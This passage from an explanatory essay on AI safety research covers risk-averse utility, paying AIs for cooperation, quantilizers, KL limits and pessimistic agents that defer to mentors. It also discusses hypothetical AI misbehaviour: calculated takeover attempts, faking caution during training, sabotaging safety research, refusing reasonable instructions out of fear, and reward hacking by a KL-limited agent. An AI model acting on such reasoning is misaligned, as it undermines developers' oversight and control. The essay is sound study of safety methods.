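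CARA agents also go to extremes to avoid losses. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 owns $2,000,000 and faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all. It would give up all but about $1,382 to remove that risk, because that amount already brings its utility within a millionth of the ceiling. It would reject option C, which carries a rare loss of 2,000,000, far more firmly than an agent that maximized CVaR.

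Utility also has no lower bound if wealth, or whatever the AI uses wealth for, can fall below zero. In one of Forethought's examples, a one-in-100-million chance of ending up at −2,000 makes the AI refuse a near-certain prize of any size. Like CVaR, CARA therefore removes fanaticism about gains but not about losses.

An AI this afraid of disasters might try to take over to prevent them. Forethought replies that a small payment can make a disaster much less bad by the AI's own standards. At an α of 0.01, an extra $394 reduces the badness of an enormous loss by about 98 percent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with even odds of success, it faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without payment. If it cooperates with a 51 percent chance of being paid, its chance of catastrophe without payment is 9.8 percent. The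 chance of catastrophe with payment adds the equivalent of just under 0.2 percent, for a total just under 10 percent. Cooperating is therefore slightly better for the AI, provided the money would still be useful to it during the catastrophe.

The same fear could make an AI refuse reasonable instructions. If it is 90 percent confident that it could receive and spend its pay even in a catastrophe, it will tolerate an instruction that makes catastrophe about ten times more likely. It would need to be more than 99.9 percent confident to tolerate a thousandfold increase. Harmless instructions could easily multiply a minuscule starting risk by that much. Forethought admits it hasn't completely solved this problem.

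### Would a cautious AI still be useful?

Companies want AI systems that take sensible risks with large sums, so Forethought proposes making the AI cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds already pay traders who are careful with their own money in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. A CARA agent also doesn't have to become lazy when it is rich, because its utility function describes how it chooses between gambles and doesn't determine how hard it will work for another dollar.

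The experiments suggest that it takes care to keep a model's caution about its own money from spreading to the decisions it makes for users. Zhang and colleagues found that this caution partly spread to a user's money and to lives saved. The spread is encouraging evidence that the model learned a general attitude, but it could make the model less useful to people who want to maximize their average return. Dhoot and colleagues wrote constitutions telling the model to follow the user's attitude to risk, and in their Gemma models the caution spread only weakly to a user's money.

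Work that is hard to check poses another problem, because a misaligned AI could hand over safety research that looks good but secretly helps it take over later. One critic discussing Forethought's proposal argued that developers can only buy work as good as they can measure. Forethought suggests deferring part of the payment until people can judge the work properly. In its example, doing good work would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 percent to zero, and the AI thinks it has a 51 percent chance of being paid. A promise of about $633 in five years would then be enough to persuade it to do good work. This works only if people can eventually tell good work from bad and the AI expects them to. An AI that had learned to prefer immediate rewards would also demand a larger payment.

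### Would the caution be real?

An AI that already had ambitious plans might imitate risk aversion during training and abandon it when it had a real opportunity to carry them out. This threatens every method of shaping an AI's goals, but Forethought gives several reasons why risk aversion may be less vulnerable. Many different goals are acceptable, even wanting paperclips, as long as the AI is cautious about resources. The utility function is also simple, so a model might learn it before it can deceive its developers. In one earlier experiment, a single pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse.

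That experiment shows that a few examples can easily make a model give cautious answers, but later training might undo the change just as easily. A critic of Forethought's proposal found it somewhat implausible that caution would generalize as hoped in an AI that was already seriously misaligned, and worried that such an AI might become too cautious to accept any deal at all. One of the proposal's authors agreed that nobody can be confident about generalization this far from training, and said the claim was only that the chances were good enough to justify larger experiments.

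### A quiet deal or a failed takeover

There is also an argument for leaving AIs willing to gamble. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that was very likely to fail. If developers caught it, they could study it and use the incident to persuade governments and rival companies to act. A cautious AI would instead accept payment to reveal its goals, and a laboratory's report of that deal would probably alarm people much less than an attempted takeover.

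Proponents of the proposal reply that this strategy needs an AI with a real chance of winning, perhaps more than 1 percent, or it wouldn't try. A failed attempt might also leave ambiguous evidence, which sceptics could dismiss as a malfunction. Risk-averse AIs could provide reproducible evidence. Anyone with access to the model could give it money, tell it to donate it all to a particular charity, and see whether it spent any on something else.

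The critic still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously, and doubted that companies would use a model that openly accepted such deals. Companies might retrain the model until it stopped accepting them, but this could just select for an AI that hides its goals better. Even so, the critic guessed that, overall, cautious AIs would be preferable if developers could choose, though they might keep some risk-neutral ones for experiments.

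## Can limiting how hard an agent optimizes avoid the gambles?

Risk-averse training changes how much an agent values large payoffs. Developers could instead leave the objective unchanged and limit how thoroughly the agent searches for ways to achieve it. An agent that settles for a good option, or sticks to options that people might choose, is less likely to choose a strange plan with an enormous score.

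### Accepting anything good enough

In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold and takes the first option that exceeds it. Such an agent can still choose option B. If the threshold is an average return of 0.5, both A and B pass, and the agent takes whichever it considers first. If the threshold is 1.5, only B passes.

A different threshold, such as a 90 percent chance of getting at least 1, would exclude B but allow option D, which yields 2 with 99 percent probability and otherwise loses 2,000,000.

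A satisficer might also build or hire a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this objection and introduces the quantilizer, an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor.

### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution π₀, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a person would take that action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

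Suppose people take option A about 80 percent of the time, take nothing about 20 percent of the time, and take B once in a million times. B ranks highest, followed by A. With q at 1 percent, the top fraction contains every choice of B, and the rest are A. The quantilizer therefore takes B once in 10,000 times and A the rest of the time.

The quantilizer still ranks B above A, as any risk-neutral agent would. The only reason it rarely takes B is that people rarely do. If people took B 1 percent of the time, this quantilizer would always take it.

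No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution:

π(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be unknown to both the agent and its designers. As long as c is never negative, the expected harm satisfies

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm of the base distribution

A quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as ordinary behaviour when q is 10 percent, and at most 100 times as much when q is 1 percent.

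Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and that action did all the harm, the expected harm would exceed the bound. A method that is safe for every possible pattern of harm must therefore keep each action's probability within 1/q times its original value. Giving the best actions as much probability as this cap allows yields the most utility.

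This also limits how often a quantilizer would delegate its task to a maximizer. If people would build a maximizer only once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would build one at most once in 10 million times.

### Why the cap holds where an average penalty fails

A KL penalty can leave rare disasters almost unrestricted because it averages over all actions. In the earlier example, a policy raised the probability of extreme answers from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If each such answer did a trillion units of harm, expected harm would rise from 1 unit to 10 million. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent could raise it to at most 100.

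On average, the quantilizer can depart further from ordinary behaviour than the other policy does. Its KL divergence from the base distribution can be as high as log(100), or about 4.6 nats, roughly 30,000 times the other policy's. But it spreads the change over many actions instead of concentrating it on a few.

Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that many ways of combining reward with imitation lack this protection. For example, an agent might subtract a penalty for unusual actions from each action's score and take the action with the highest total. It would settle on a single action, and nothing would limit the harm that action could do. The usual KL objective keeps some randomness, but it can multiply an action's probability by an arbitrarily large factor if the reward is high enough.

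PPO's cap on density ratios doesn't give the same guarantee either. The cap is relative to the previous policy, not a fixed base policy, so small increases can build up from batch to batch.

Best-of-N sampling makes an action at most N times as likely as in a single draw, because the action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws. This cap limits how much harm can grow but doesn't prevent it from growing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the loss from a reward model's errors grows in proportion to the square root of N until it reaches a ceiling.

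### How small should the top fraction be?

A smaller q raises the agent's average measured utility but weakens the guarantee. If ordinary behaviour does an average hidden harm of k, Carey's lower bound on the quantilizer's true value is its average measured utility minus k/q. The table illustrates this for measured utility with a standard normal distribution and k = 0.01.

| Top fraction q | Average measured utility | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed true value |
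|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

A q of about 3 percent gives the best guarantee here. To find this q, developers would need to know how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does, and rare disasters make this hard to estimate. If k were 1 instead of 0.01, no row would guarantee a positive value.

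The gains are also modest. Picking from the top 1 percent gives 2.67 standard deviations above average, while the best of a million options would give about 4.9. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that such limits would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not just the dangerous parts.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. Ordinary actions may have large unintended harms and benefits that roughly cancel out. Suppose people's actions do an average of 1,000 units of hidden harm and 1,000 units of hidden good. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent could do 100,000 units of harm and none of the good. Carey concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation offers any guarantee. He thinks quantilizing suits tasks where doing somewhat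 better than a person is enough, and where the measured utility and the demonstrations together cover everything important.

### Many small choices

The protection can disappear when an agent makes many choices in a row. For example, if one combination of 20 two-position switches causes a disaster, a person who sets each switch at random will cause it about once in a million tries. An agent might instead set each switch by quantilizing with q at 50 percent, using a flawed utility function that always favours the disastrous setting. That agent will cause the disaster every time, although it is only twice as likely as the person to choose the disastrous setting for any one switch.

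n separate choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/q)ⁿ. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total harm is still at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, but harm that depends on a combination of choices can exceed that limit.

The agent could avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, but it would gain much less. Suppose it makes 100 independent choices, each among options whose utilities follow a standard normal distribution. Choosing from the top 1 percent of options each time gives a total about 267 above average, while choosing from the top 1 percent of complete plans gives a total only about 27 above average, because the plans' totals have a standard deviation of 10.

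### Where does a safe base distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if you can't identify the rotten one. But this only works if the heap is mostly good, and the paper leaves open where a similarly trusted distribution of actions would come from.

Training a model to imitate people, as developers already do with language models, may not be enough, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't be sure what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer built on the imitator with q at 1 percent could take that action 10 percent of the time.

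Their main theorem concerns KL limits and an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. Any model of human behaviour has a modified version in which the person acts normally until some event first happens, then starts maximizing the agent's reward. If describing this change takes n extra bits, the modified model starts with at least 2^(−n) times the weight of the original. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data before then can separate them. Once it happens, an agent can switch to near-maximal reward while adding only about n bits of KL divergence from the imitator, even if no real person would ever act that way.

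More training data makes this harder only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. The agent earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. Its KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which reliably earned 0.5 points. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once both sides were sending empty messages, Mixtral also predicted more of them.

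GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's 89 percent of the time, and to that of agents with a 10-nat limit 85 percent of the time. A 10-nat limit still allows an agent to adopt a pattern that the base model would follow in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data kept silent in this way.

The study is small, with six agents in the final comparison, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. But the study shows that a limited total budget can be enough for a permanent change in behaviour. The cap on density ratios would have been stricter in this case. With q at 1 percent for the whole conversation, a pattern that the base model follows once in 22,000 conversations could appear in at most one in 220.

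### Imitators that ask for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

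As long as the set contains the correct model, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would. A quantilizer or a KL limit based on these lower probabilities therefore keeps the agent at least as close to the real person as intended, and the agent never takes an action that the person would never take.

In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. At one point, the person would have made a particular recommendation 22 percent of the time. One plausible model put this at 11 percent, so the imitator used that figure. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

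That example had about half a million possible models, one of which was exactly right. Nobody can expect an exact model of real human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that they don't know how to approximate the method efficiently. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour would limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

### Agents that expect the worst

An agent can also be pessimistic about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers the most plausible models of its environment, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its beliefs. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It hands control to a mentor, such as a human, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

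"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible model in which the world works as usual until the event happens, and all rewards are zero from then on. The agent's experience can't refute this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor.

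The agent still learns to do at least as well as its mentor, and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to prefer the action worth 1.

This pessimism differs from risk aversion because it protects against long shots only when their odds are uncertain. If the agent doesn't know option B's odds and has seen B lose 10,000 times, then in one plausible model B never wins, so the agent takes A. But if B's chance of winning is one in a million in all the agent's plausible models, B's worst-case average reward is still 2, and the agent takes B. To refuse B when the odds are known, the agent needs another reason, such as a mentor who has never taken B.

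Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because they could add little and might bring −L. With L at 1,000, an agent that expects 0.9 per step would reject a scheme offering 1 if it saw more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of getting −1,000. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1 or lower.

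Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent itself never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor does, and that it eventually matches its best mentor at almost every step. However, the agent learns about good strategies by letting mentors take over at random, and these takeovers can take a long time to become rare. On the schedule in their theorem, with γ at 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and about 4 percent after a trillion. The agent also relies on a form of Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly.

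Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues rely on more familiar assumptions in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent measures how much its current situation differs from earlier ones and asks a mentor for help when the difference is too large. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become ever rarer, even if some mistakes are permanent. But the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation requires ten numbers, halving the guaranteed maximum gap between the agent's average performance and the mentor's takes about four million times as many steps.

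### Tests with language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Recent experiments test related ideas on best-of-N sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the selection strength that gives the highest true reward, much like finding the best q in the table above.

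In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a simple form of pessimism. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. They then drew N answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B, with N up to 512. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

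| How the answer is chosen | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets of questions, although the researchers had trained the network only on grade-school maths. On the two less familiar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. This supports staying close to ordinary behaviour, but also suggests the reward model was a poor guide on those sets.

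The collapse on mixed reasoning also shows that a loose cap guarantees little. Best-of-512 can make an answer at most 512 times as likely, but if one answer in 100 is bad and scores highly, it will still pick a bad answer almost every time.

Yu and colleagues also argue that limits on the whole distribution of chosen answers are too conservative, because they penalize unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their penalty adjusts to each answer, but it doesn't cap how likely any answer can become. If the reward model gave one strange string a score of 2,000,000, an ordinary penalty would be too small to make a difference.
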